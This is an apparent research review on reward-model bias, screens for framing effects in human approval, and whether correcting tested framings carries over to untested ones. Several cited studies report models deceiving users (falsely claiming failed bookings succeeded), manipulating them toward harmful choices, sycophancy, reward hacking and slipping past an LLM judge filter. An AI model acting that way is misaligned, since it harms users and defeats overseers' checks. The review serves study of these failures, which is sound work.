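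The researchers measured no framing except length in the answers picked, so these tests don't show whether pressure moved to another framing. Where the picks got worse, it could be due to bias substitution or overcorrection. A counterfactual screen would avoid the mistake in the recipe example, since both answers in a counterfactual pair respond to the same prompt. Fein's correction also uses same-prompt comparisons and did better than the other correction. That is mildly encouraging for screens, although the two corrections differ in other ways.

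### A judge that filters simulated approval

An older experiment comes closer to discarding approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the approval of simulated users. Another language model played the user and rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. Training made the behaviour in the best-rated sixteenth of conversations more likely and the behaviour in the worst-rated sixteenth less likely. The new policy then held more conversations, and the cycle repeated.

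The researchers built four tasks in which bad behaviour would please the user. Therapy users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as gambling, and users with political questions wanted agreement. Users seeking advice were considering something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later in the conversation if they went ahead. Users in the booking task wanted a ticket, but the booking tool always failed and they couldn't see the error. Without a filter, the policies learned, as expected, to encourage the harmful habits, agree with users' politics and nudge advice seekers towards the harmful choice. In the booking task, they learned to say that failed bookings had gone through, and sometimes they talked the user out of booking, for example by asking whether New York was a good idea in that weather.

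Williams and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and veto any in which the assistant behaved harmfully. A vetoed conversation could not be used as a good example, even if the user had liked it. They tried several versions, including a judge given written principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a rule that turned vetoed conversations into examples to avoid. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best.

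In the booking task, the filter stopped the policy from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded, but the policy learned to steer users away from booking instead. This steering had already appeared without the filter. The result resembles the count of 1,000 approvals, where removing one kind of undeserved approval gave the other kinds a larger share of what was left.

However, the judge was supposed to catch this steering. Its input included the failed tool calls, and its instructions gave hiding an error from the user as an example of deception, but it passed these conversations anyway. This differs from an incomplete screen, whose designers never test for the exploit at all. Lying about a booking is also a problem with content, not framing.

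The filter worked better in the therapy and political tasks, where the conversations that passed it were much less problematic than the policy's usual output. In the booking and advice tasks, harmful conversations remained common among those that passed. Williams and colleagues report that even in the therapy and political tasks, policies could learn to behave harmfully from borderline conversations that the judge had passed.

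A remedy that left the approval unchanged and mixed standard safety examples into the training data worked no better. Even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data, the therapy policy learned to give harmful encouragement. But the safety examples made policies score better on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

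When only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the policy learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved well with almost everyone else. A screen that compares average approval across all users could easily miss a framing that works on only one in fifty.

### Training models to answer consistently

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studied training that makes a model give similar answers when the prompt, answer format or sampling method changes. This takes less human work because nobody has to supply correct answers. Like a screen, it relies on the hope that whatever stays the same under irrelevant changes is more likely to be sound.

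They first fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults, producing 108 misaligned models. The reward-hacking models exploited loopholes in how a task was scored, for instance by writing code that passed only the known tests. Others behaved harmfully in many areas after narrow training on bad advice, a fault known as emergent misalignment. The sycophantic models confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems, and the last group relied on irrelevant cues in restaurant reviews.

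Two of the seven training methods use pairs of prompts, one plain and one with a biasing cue such as the user's wrong answer. Bias-augmented consistency training teaches the model to answer the cued prompt as it answered the plain one. Activation consistency training matches the model's internal activations on the two prompts. In the other five methods, the model writes its own training answers. One of these keeps the most probable of three samples, and another keeps an answer only if it matches the one the model gives in a different format.

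| Fault | Share of runs, all methods, in which it fell | Change with bias-augmented training (points) | Change with activation training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Irrelevant cues | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Reward hacking generally fell and sycophancy generally rose, although the rise under bias-augmented training varied too much across runs to be statistically reliable. The two were studied in separate sets of models, so these results don't show sycophancy replacing reward hacking within any model. Africa and Mani did measure one other behaviour, compliance with harmful requests, in the same models. Its average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with an increase in 489 of 494 runs. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that one fault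 replaced another.

Africa and Mani's main explanation is a shift in the distribution of training answers. A model trained on new answers moves toward their style and content, even if those answers weren't selected for quality. Choosing the highest-scoring answer should increase a fault only if higher-scoring answers show it more often, and in most cases they found little relation between an answer's score and the fault. In reward-hacking models, training on a single unselected answer worked about as well as training on the best of up to 16.

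This explanation fits sycophancy less well. As a control, Africa and Mani trained each model on the single answer it produced by always taking the most likely next token, with no scoring or selection. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points, but sycophancy fell by only 0.7. Sycophancy rose by 4.2 points when the model kept its most probable sample and by 7.8 when it revised its own draft. They conclude that scoring and selection drive the rise in sycophancy, while the shift in distribution drives the fall in the other two faults.

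They also suggest that some faults are more stable than others. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, whereas reward hacks varied a great deal. The training answers that a small and a large model produced for the same prompts differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Training for agreement may therefore preserve a stable fault like sycophancy while removing an unstable one like reward hacking.

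The starting model also matters. Africa and Mani's sycophantic models were often sycophantic on the plain prompts, so teaching them to match those answers spread the sycophancy to other prompts. Earlier researchers had used the two paired-prompt methods on ordinary models, whose plain answers were mostly sound, so the training reinforced good behaviour. Among the Llama models in Africa and Mani's study, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in the base versions but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions.

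Most of these methods use no outside approval. But Africa and Mani also trained on answers picked by a reward model, from the same Skywork family as the one in the length-charge runs, and again saw less reward hacking and more sycophancy. Ordinary selection by a reward model can therefore increase sycophancy without any requirement for consistency.

### Which results bear on the question

| Experiment | Source of approval | What the researchers corrected or removed | Did they train a policy? | What they measured outside the correction |
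|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length charge, Lamparth and colleagues | A reward model | A fixed amount per token | Yes | Confidence, sycophancy and accuracy |
| Best of 64, Lamparth and colleagues | Five reward models | An estimated effect of length | No | Quality only |
| Judge filter, Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Conversations judged harmful | Yes | Other harmful behaviour |
| Consistency training, Africa and Mani | Mostly none | Differences between answers | Yes | General ability and harmful compliance |

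The length penalty experiment is the best evidence that pressure can move to a framing outside the correction, because it has a trained policy, a control without the penalty and a measurement of something the correction didn't cover. However, nobody tested whether the policy's confidence rose because confidence was rewarded. The booking task clearly shows that a policy can fall back on another exploit when a filter removes the first, but that filter didn't do what it was designed to do. In the best-of-64 tests, the damage may have come from using the wrong comparison to estimate the effect of length. The rise in sycophancy under consistency training is better evidence of which behaviours survive selection than of what a screened policy would turn to next.

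Other researchers have used counterfactual methods in policy training, but applied them to reward models rather than human approval. Lamparth and colleagues include several in a survey of 30 bias corrections. Srivastava and colleagues trained a policy with their reward model, which learns from answers with one quality deliberately changed. The policy reached a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 59.9%, against 52.4% with an ordinary reward model. In 2026 Kim and co-authors added counterfactual pairs to a reward model's training data, and the resulting policy's win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2% while its answers got shorter. Wang and colleagues, who train reward models toward counterfactual invariance, reduced the bias they targeted and improved accuracy with one version of their method. Another version lowered accuracy on film reviews by up to 21 points, though a failed training run may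 explain the drop.

These studies come closest to a real screen, and their results are mostly good, but they hardly checked for other exploits. Srivastava's team tracked the length of answers and, in tests that picked the best of several answers, found that refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.1 to 0.7 points. According to the survey, neither Kim's team nor Wang's measured any framing outside the correction in the trained policy's answers. Their policies could therefore have improved overall while relying more on a framing that nobody measured.

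The missing experiment would collect people's approval, screen it for a few chosen framings, and train one policy on the approval that passes and another on the unscreened approval. It would then compare how often the two policies use a framing that the screen left out, and test whether that framing wins people's approval. In the example of the patient choosing between two treatments, the researchers would screen for length, flattery and confidence, then count how often each policy lists its recommended treatment first.

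## Does insensitivity to tested framings carry over to untested ones?

Developers who train a reward model to ignore length might hope that it will ignore other framings too. If it learned to score only the substance of an answer, listing treatment A first would not raise a policy's score, even if nobody had tested the effect of order. Testing an incomplete list of framings might then be enough. Most of the evidence concerns reward models, which training can change. A screen for human approval does not change the people, so any carry-over there would need another cause.

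### Training without naming the framings

Srivastava and colleagues designed their method, Crome, for cases where nobody can list the framings in advance. It combines the two kinds of training pair introduced earlier: answers that differ in one edited quality, and answers marked as tied when paired with an unrelated question. The researchers started with about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection of preferences, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, to identify five qualities and make the edits.

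The ties teach the reward model what to ignore. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores, a tied pair adds this loss:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\right], \qquad \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

The loss is lowest when the two answers score the same. Suppose two answers about medical treatments, one of them flattering, appear under a question about mending a bicycle. If the flattering one scores 2 points higher, the loss is 1.13 instead of the minimum of 0.69, and training narrows the gap. Training also discourages score gaps caused by any other difference in framing between the two answers, including differences nobody has noticed.

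The main test of robustness used reWordBench, which takes comparisons from the standard test RewardBench and alters the text in ways that should not change which answer is better. The alterations include paraphrases, typos, added quotation marks and irrelevant comments in code. Crome's training included none of them by design. The table gives the share of pairs in which each reward model scored the better answer higher. RRM, an earlier method, expands the training data with answers taken from other questions.

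| Reward model | UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

Crome did best on the reworded text, although it had no advantage on data like its training data. It led RRM by 8 points on the reworded text, but it already led by 5.3 points on the original comparisons in RewardBench. Srivastava and colleagues found that rewording reduced accuracy by 19.8% for Crome and 21.5% for RRM, relative to each model's accuracy on the original comparisons. The gain in robustness itself was therefore small. The researchers had to rebuild the reworded set, reWordBench, from its published description because its creators had not released the data.

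Most of the alterations also damage the text mechanically. A reward model can learn to ignore typing errors and still give higher scores to compliments or a confident tone. The researchers acknowledge that generalization to entirely new kinds of spurious feature "remains an empirical question".

Every version with tied pairs did better than a version trained only on quality edits, so the robustness doesn't come only from teaching the model what to reward. When a weaker language model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the edits, the lead over RRM on reWordBench shrank from 8.0 points to 3.2. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how well the edits isolate one quality.

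Srivastava and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for optimism. In their idealised model, the error in the learned reward depends mainly on the number of real qualities and only logarithmically on the number of spurious features. With five qualities, going from 10 spurious features to 1,000 would take only about two and a half times as many examples to keep the relevant term in the error bound constant. However, the theorem assumes that each edit changes one quality without changing any other quality or any spurious feature. Adding an omitted side effect to a medical answer breaks that assumption because it also makes the answer longer.

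The tied pairs are meant to deal with such side effects, but a reward model could fit them perfectly by giving every irrelevant answer the same low score, while still rewarding flattery in relevant answers. Nothing suggests that Crome's models learned exactly this rule, but the ties cannot rule it out. They are weakest for framings that have an effect only in context. For example, which treatment comes first is unlikely to matter when the question is about bicycles, so a tie there provides little information about the effect of order when a patient asks about treatments.

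### Separating reasons from framings inside the model

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also avoids naming the framings. A reward model turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. The paper's method splits this representation into two parts and computes the reward from only one of them. Training fits a second scorer to predict people's preferences from the other part, while changing the representation so that this scorer fails. A penalty limits how much information the part used for the reward can hold, and a further term requires the two parts together to preserve the original representation.

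The researchers tested two framings. On mathematics problems, the factored model's average reward barely changed with the length of the answer, while rival reward models mostly gave longer answers lower rewards. For dialogue, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data, and to 30% of both preferred and rejected answers in the test data. Compared with training on clean data, an ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy on test data like its training data, and the factored model lost 1.7. On four other dialogue tests, the losses averaged 5.8 and 1.1 points, respectively.

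This method is the more encouraging of the two when the list of framings is incomplete, since one procedure handled both framings without being told about either. But the training objective defines the useful part of the representation by how well it predicts preferences, and a framing that reliably sways people also predicts their preferences. Nothing in the objective would make such a framing count as irrelevant, and the second scorer's failure could even push it into the part that sets the reward. The objective alone doesn't explain why the planted phrase did so little harm, so it gives no assurance that the method would ignore a framing people really respond to.

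### Penalising a framing by name

The training penalty of Wang and colleagues works only on a framing that someone has named. For length, it has this form:

$$\lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

Here $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in length bin $m$, MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far apart two distributions are, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

The researchers tested this on four kinds of bias: sycophancy, length, reliance on irrelevant concepts in reviews, and demographic discrimination. In the sycophancy test, they sampled 50 answers to each prompt from the trained policy. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 contained the planted phrase "Yes, you are right." on 92.7% of prompts. The penalty cut this to 62.6%, or to 19.8% when they applied it separately to preferred and rejected answers.

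In each case, the penalty targeted the same bias that was later measured, so these successes do not show that reducing one bias also reduces another. In the discrimination test, the separate version of the penalty covered gender, race and age together, and it reduced average discrimination. But when the text only implied a person's gender, the gender score rose from 0.181 to 0.264, while the scores for race and age fell. This rise in a bias that the penalty covered is a small warning, and it leaves little reason to assume that the penalty reduces biases it does not cover.

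A penalty of this kind can nevertheless affect an unnamed framing that is correlated with a named one. Take the Gaussian model again, where approval is $q + f_1 + f_2$ and the tested and untested framings have correlation $\rho$. If the reward gives them weights 1, $w_1$ and $w_2$, its covariance with the tested framing is $w_1 + \rho w_2$. Independence requires this to be zero. The closest fit to the original approval that meets the requirement, in the least-squares sense, is

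$$r = q - \rho f_1 + f_2$$

The reward model keeps its full weight on the untested framing and offsets it with a weight on the tested one. Training a policy on this reward at $\beta = 0.5$ shifts the average untested framing by $2(1-\rho^2)$.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Shift in the untested framing, no correction | After a perfect counterfactual screen | After a perfect independence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
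| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 2 | 0.4 |

When the tested and untested framings are uncorrelated, insensitivity to one does not carry over to the other. At a correlation of 0.9, the penalty removes most of the untested exploit because the two framings are nearly the same. At −0.5, the penalty makes the exploit worse than it would be with no correction, but not as bad as the counterfactual screen makes it.

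The penalty removes the correlation between scores and length across the whole collection by making the reward depend on length in a new way. If the correlation was 0.5 before the penalty, lengthening one answer by a standard deviation and changing nothing else lowers its score by half a point. A test with counterfactual pairs would detect this dependence, which a test of independence would miss.

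### Biases that a linear correction leaves behind

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for several biases in the same five reward models. Their correction is the one from the best-of-64 tests, which removes a direction from a reward model's internal activations. The direction $p$ is the difference between the average activations of answers with and without a feature, scaled to length 1. Removing it changes an answer's activation $h$ to

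$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

The test of length bias compared wrong answers to school mathematics problems with correct answers in a short form of about 170 words and a padded form of about 480. The oldest model, DeBERTa, favoured the padded answers. Several newer models were instead more likely to prefer a wrong answer when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, so this looks like overcorrection for a tested framing. Removing the length direction narrowed the gap between the short and padded forms in both kinds of model.

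All five models also penalised doubt. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five also favoured some positions in a list of options over others, so a reward model could plausibly score an answer differently if it named treatment A first. The linear correction reduced the penalty for doubt in every model and the effect of position in three.

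The corrections also worked on new data. On RewardBench 2, a broader test, correcting for length with a direction estimated from mathematics answers cut the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and length from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on that test across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. But these results show that the length correction carries over to new prompts, which is different from carrying over to a new framing. Even the carry-over to new prompts had limits, since the researchers estimated a new direction for open-ended requests instead of reusing the one from mathematics.

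The method did not work well on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred the response that agreed in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement could not reduce this without making the models worse in other ways, such as by weakening their preference for agreement when the user was right. Agreement is partly a framing and partly a sign of a correct answer, and one direction in the model seems to represent both.

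Few designers would have thought to list the last bias. Scores were correlated with how much more closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models than that of others. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some writing styles. Fein and colleagues argue that no global correction can remove this effect, because it is entangled with content and varies with the prompt.

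These results count against broad carry-over. The developers of the newer models had worked to remove the reward for length, but the models still responded to doubt, position, users' suggestions and writing style. However, nobody trained the same models without that work for comparison, so some of these biases might have been larger without it.

### A framing that arrives with good answers

A harder test is to plant a new framing in the data and see whether a reward model built for robustness learns to reward it. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) did this with the word "AI". The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either a helpful, safe answer that kept mentioning AI or a poor or harmful one that did not mention it. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers on quality, and they trained reward models on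 its rankings.

Given two answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of similar pairs. When the researchers trained the policy on that reward model, the share of answers mentioning AI rose from 19% to 100%.

They repeated the training with three reward models designed to resist spurious features. WARM averages the weights of several reward models. InfoRM limits how much information about an answer can reach the score. RRM is the data-augmentation method used as Crome's baseline. The table shows the highest share of answers that mentioned AI and how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's answers to the original policy's.

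| Reward model | Answers mentioning AI | Preferred to the original policy |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | over 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

All three gave higher scores to answers with the planted word. RRM and InfoRM slowed its spread, but the policies trained with them also improved less. Hahm and colleagues did not test Crome or the factored model, so the result doesn't refute either, but they did test closely related methods. Crome follows RRM in using data augmentation, and Yang and colleagues describe their method as an extension of InfoRM.

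The planted link between the word and quality was unusually strong, but a weaker one also had an effect. When the answers mentioning AI were only slightly better than the others, picking the best of 16 answers raised their share from 11% to 33%. When both kinds of answer were about equally good, the share did not rise. In another test, the researchers mixed the planted pairs into ordinary preference data, and the resulting reward model amplified the word even when those pairs made up only 5% of the data.

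One of their experiments shows that a framing can spread even when approval doesn't reward it directly. It used four reward models from other developers, all of which preferred answers without "AI" when the content was similar. These models would pass a counterfactual screen for a preference for the word. Yet choosing the highest-scoring of several answers from the altered policy still increased the share that mentioned AI, because the better answers happened to contain it. Similarly, in the Gaussian model, length can rise after a perfect screen because it is correlated with something that approval still rewards.

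Insensitivity fails to carry over only if the reward model itself learns to favour an untested framing. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned two ordinary models that did not link the word "AI" with quality, then trained them using reward models fitted to the tampered data. The share of answers mentioning AI rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. The effect was much weaker than in the altered policy, but here the reward models had caused it.

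### How many environments it takes

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) gives a mathematical account of such failures. It studies predictors trained on data from several environments, which differ in how spurious features relate to the correct label. Invariant risk minimization looks for features whose relationship to the label is the same in every environment, in the hope of excluding the spurious ones.

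Two spurious features can each fail a stability check while their sum passes. For example, approval might be collected at two clinics, with length and pushing a default as the spurious features. At the first clinic, approved answers average 1 unit above the mean for length and 3 above the mean for pushing a default, and rejected answers are equally far below. At the second, the figures are 3 and 1. The spread around these averages is the same at both clinics. Each feature's relationship to approval differs between the clinics, but their sum averages 4 for approved answers at both. A predictor that uses the sum therefore looks invariant, and it fits the data better than one that uses only reasons.

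A third clinic, where the averages are 1 and 1, would expose it, because the sum there is only 2. In general, if the spread is equal in every environment, a combination of spurious features with weights $p$ escapes detection when $p^\top \mu_e$ has the same non-zero value in every environment $e$, where $\mu_e$ lists the features' averages for approved answers. This gives one equation per environment and one unknown per spurious feature. A solution exists if there are no more environments than spurious features and the environments' averages are linearly independent. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that in the linear case, apart from degenerate cases, a predictor that passes must ignore the spurious features once the environments outnumber them. With 20 spurious features, this requires at least 21 sufficiently different environments.

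A similar count applies to counterfactual pairs, although their theorem does not address them. In a linear reward, a pair that varies only length shows the weight on length but not the weight on order, so twenty separate framings would need twenty such tests.

For nonlinear predictors, having many training environments is no longer enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only reasons on data resembling the training environments and falls back on spurious features elsewhere. It comes very close to satisfying the invariance condition because it uses the spurious features only on examples that hardly ever occur in training. Adding environments would not rule it out unless they covered the range of those features. A neural reward model is nonlinear, so its score could stay steady under the changes in length that a screen included and still respond to much larger ones.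 The construction proves that such a predictor exists but doesn't show that ordinary training would find it. However, optimisation tends to move a policy away from the answers on which developers checked the reward, and this kind of predictor fails on answers unlike those seen in training.

### Editing only some of the reasons

The other half of a screen edits the reasons in an answer and checks that approval changes. It also needs a list of reasons to edit, and if developers train on the edits, an incomplete list can do harm. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2022) showed this with training examples that people had edited just enough to change the correct label.

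Suppose a model labels each answer as good or bad using scores for its dose and its warnings. Given the label, the two scores are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and both average +1 in good answers and −1 in bad ones. The best predictor weights them equally and is right 92% of the time. Suppose we then add a copy of every answer in which an editor has corrected or spoiled the dose, left the warnings alone and switched the label. Good and bad answers in the combined data now have the same distribution of warning scores, so the best predictor ignores the warnings, and its accuracy on ordinary answers falls to 84%.

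On new questions where the dose carries no information, the model trained without edits would still be right 76% of the time, while the model trained with edits would do no better than chance. Joshi and He reached the same conclusion in a theoretical model and in experiments on two language tasks. Edits taught models to use the features that people had changed, but could keep them from learning other useful features and could strengthen existing spurious correlations.

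A reward model trained on pairs of answers is less exposed to this problem. If two answers have identical warnings, the pair gives no information about how much warnings should count, so training on it need not reduce their weight to zero. But training on many pairs that differ only in dose could still make the model weigh dose more heavily relative to everything else. Tied pairs carry a further risk. One version of Crome rewrites the worse answer to match the better one on the listed qualities and labels the two a tie. If they still differ in a quality that nobody listed, training on that label pushes the reward model to ignore a real reason for preferring one answer.

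Crome's results are compatible with some harm of this kind. On the RewardBench category with the subtlest comparisons between chat answers, it scored 1 to 3 points below RRM in three of six settings, although it scored higher overall in all six. A list of five qualities may have left out something that matters in those comparisons, but other differences between the methods could also explain the lower scores.

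### When carry-over is plausible

A reward model's insensitivity to a tested framing is most likely to carry over to an untested one that closely resembles it. Compliments at the start and end of an answer probably affect similar internal features, so training against one may well reduce the reward for the other. The order in which an answer presents two treatments has no such connection with its length. Even if two framings are correlated in the original data, the correlation may break after training if the policy starts to change one without the other.

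Training pairs that differ in many framings at once are more promising than pairs that vary one named framing, provided that the unlisted framing varies among the pairs and has its effect in the context where they appear. The pairs still need accurate labels, and the quality edits need to cover the reasons that matter. Even then, a reward model can learn to reward a framing that good answers in the preference data tend to share, as happened with the word "AI".

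With human approval, insensitivity could also carry over through the raters. A screen that discards approval swayed by flattery may mostly discard the judgements of hasty raters, who may also be the ones swayed by the order in which options appear. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 approvals come from hasty raters and 700 from careful ones. Tested framings sway 60% of the hasty approvals and 5% of the careful ones, while untested framings sway 40% and 5%. Within each group, being swayed by tested framings is independent of being swayed by untested ones. Before the screen, untested framings sway 155 approvals, or 15.5%. The screen discards 215 approvals, and untested framings sway about 81 of the remaining 785, or 10%.

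In the earlier count of 1,000 approvals, the share won by untested framings rose from 20% to 29% because no approval depended on both kinds of framing. Whether the share rises or falls therefore depends on how much both kinds influence the same judgements, and experiments on reward models cannot measure that. If the order of treatments also sways careful raters, screening out hasty ones will not remove the reward for putting a particular treatment first.

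## How much of the space of framings can a test cover?

Training a reward model to ignore one framing helps mainly with similar framings, so developers have to test most framings directly. They can't test all of them, and a test can leave four kinds of gaps. It misses a dimension if it never varies the order of two treatments, a level if it doubles an answer's length but never halves it, and a combination if it adds a compliment and reverses the order but never does both at once. If it uses only medical questions or only one group of raters, it misses other contexts or evaluators, for which the same framing may have a different effect.

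### Levels, contexts and evaluators

Developers who test only the strongest level of each framing may miss failures at milder levels. Wan and Wang (2026) found such failures in *M3-Test*, which used a different task, answering questions about pictures. They degraded the picture in five ways, such as blurring it, and garbled the question in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each change had four strengths, which gave 400 combinations. Of the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly under each change alone and under all 25 of the strongest combinations, the models got 11% to 14% wrong under at least one other combination. One reason may be that the researchers made each edit afresh, so a stronger edit didn't contain the weaker one. Approval could follow a similar pattern if a mild compliment pleases raters and an effusive one puts them off.

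The effect of a framing also varies with the subject. Hwang and colleagues described one option by its short-term consequences and the other by its long-term ones. In moral dilemmas, this framing flipped 11.5% of a small Llama model's decisions, while plain paraphrase flipped 15.5%. In medical triage, it flipped 78.8%, while paraphrase flipped 42.2%. Developers who tested this framing only on moral dilemmas would have found no effect beyond that of paraphrase.

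Evaluators differ as well. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), language models compared answers labelled with a date of either 2025 or 1950. On a set of everyday explanations, swapping the dates moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points and a Gemini model's by 16. On creative writing, the shifts were 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for the Gemini model.

An average can hide such differences. In *Framing in context*, Collins, Krzyżanowska and Hahn asked 716 people to imagine having symptoms of a fictional disease and to rate a statement in favour of a swab test. Some read that if they took the test, they would know early whether they had the disease, and others that if they didn't take it, they would not know early. The average ratings of the two statements differed by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale, which was not statistically significant. But people rated the first statement 1.12 points higher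 than the second when the scenario described the test as reliable, and 0.74 points lower when it described the test as unreliable. A screen that averaged over the two scenarios would pass this framing, and a policy could still gain approval by choosing whichever statement rated higher in each scenario.

### Combinations

Suppose developers list ten framing dimensions with three settings each, such as a neutral opening, a mild compliment and a strong one. An answer then has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible versions. If the developers vary one dimension at a time, they need only 21 versions, the original plus two alternatives for each dimension. But they will miss any framing that works only in combination. For example, a confident tone and putting treatment A first might win approval together even though neither change has an effect alone.

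In the picture experiment, the Qwen models got 26% to 29% of the questions they had answered correctly under all 40 single changes wrong under at least one combination. In one case, the model correctly answered "Black" when the picture was slightly blurred and when the question was slightly garbled, but answered "Brown" when both changes were made. When Wan and Wang reran the failed combinations, about 90% failed again. The experiment used questions with known answers, so these percentages don't carry over to approval.

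Software testers look for such failures with a covering array, a small set of versions that includes every pair of settings. The US standards institute, NIST, gives an example with four two-way choices, which have 16 combinations. Applied to an answer about two treatments, its five-row array looks like this:

| Version | Compliment | Confident tone | A listed first | Bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
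| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. The array is small because each version covers six pairs at once.

Ten dimensions form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of settings, which makes 405 combinations to cover. The 21 versions that change one dimension at a time cover 225 of them and miss the 180 in which both dimensions differ from the original. A covering array can cover all 405 in 14 versions, the smallest number possible according to *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019).

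Versions that cover every pair of settings don't necessarily cover every combination of three. Ten dimensions have 3,240 three-way combinations of settings, and 14 versions can contain at most 1,680 of them. Software testers can often accept this because most software failures depend on one or two conditions and nearly all on no more than six, according to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) add that such testing is close to exhaustive only when each variable has a few discrete values, but length and tone vary continuously. *TestifAI* (2026), which tests deep learning systems under several changes at once, notes that the method assumes most failures involve few factors. There seems to be no comparable count for approval. To include every six-way combination, developers would need at least $3^6 = 729$ versions of each answer, which a reward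 model could score but human raters could hardly read.

In the picture experiment, arrays of 25 combinations found 53% to 57% of the Qwen questions that had a failing combination, while testing the 25 strongest combinations found 65% to 68%. The arrays treated the type and strength of each change as separate factors. A failure that needs both slight blur and slightly garbled text therefore depends on four settings, and an array designed to cover pairs of settings may never include all four in one combination.

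Effects on approval can cancel out, a difficulty that software testers seldom face. If a compliment raises approval by 0.5 points and jargon lowers it by 0.5, a version with both will pass. An array can include a pair of settings and still fail to reveal the pair's effect, because other changes in the same version offset it.

### Effects that cancel in the average

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a classifier that passes every check on a single attribute but fails on combinations. In their example, race and gender are independent and evenly split, and the classifier accepts only black men and white women. It accepts half of each gender and half of each race, but rejects every black woman and every white man. They also found less extreme violations when they applied standard learning methods to real data.

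The same pattern arises in an answer about two treatments, A and B, if raters prefer a confident tone when A comes first and a tentative tone when B does. Averaged over many answers, neither tone nor order has an effect, but a policy can still gain approval by matching tone to order. The double-rewrite method of Reber and colleagues estimates an average effect, so it could miss this. Comparing approval within each pair would reveal it, because changing only the tone changes the approval of any given answer. However, single judgements are noisy, which is why researchers average them.

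If a group can combine any of $d$ attributes, there are $2^d$ groups to check. Kearns and colleagues show that the amount of data needed grows only in proportion to $d$, but that finding a group the classifier treats unfairly is computationally hard in the worst case. Ordinary learning algorithms still worked for this search on a crime data set with 18 protected attributes.

### Random samples of framings

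Developers could instead draw framings at random. If a share $p$ of framings would change approval by more than the tolerance, the chance that $n$ independent draws all pass is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 1\%$ and 300 draws, this is 4.9%. So if 300 random framings all pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Wan and Wang similarly found no failures in a sample of 300 of their garbled questions, all of which two annotators judged to have kept their meaning. Their formula gives a slightly higher upper bound of 1.3%.

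If the failure rate is at most 1%, a policy that tries 1,000 framings from the same distribution could still expect up to 10 to work. Training selects for those 10, and if the penalty is light enough, even a rare framing can come to dominate the policy's answers. Lowering the bound to one working framing in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean draws.

The bound holds only for the distribution of framings that the developers sampled. A language model that writes random framings will mostly produce familiar ones, and training may move the policy toward unfamiliar ones. The bound also assumes that the test detects every failure. If it misses half of them because of noise in the judgements, the upper bound doubles to about 2%.

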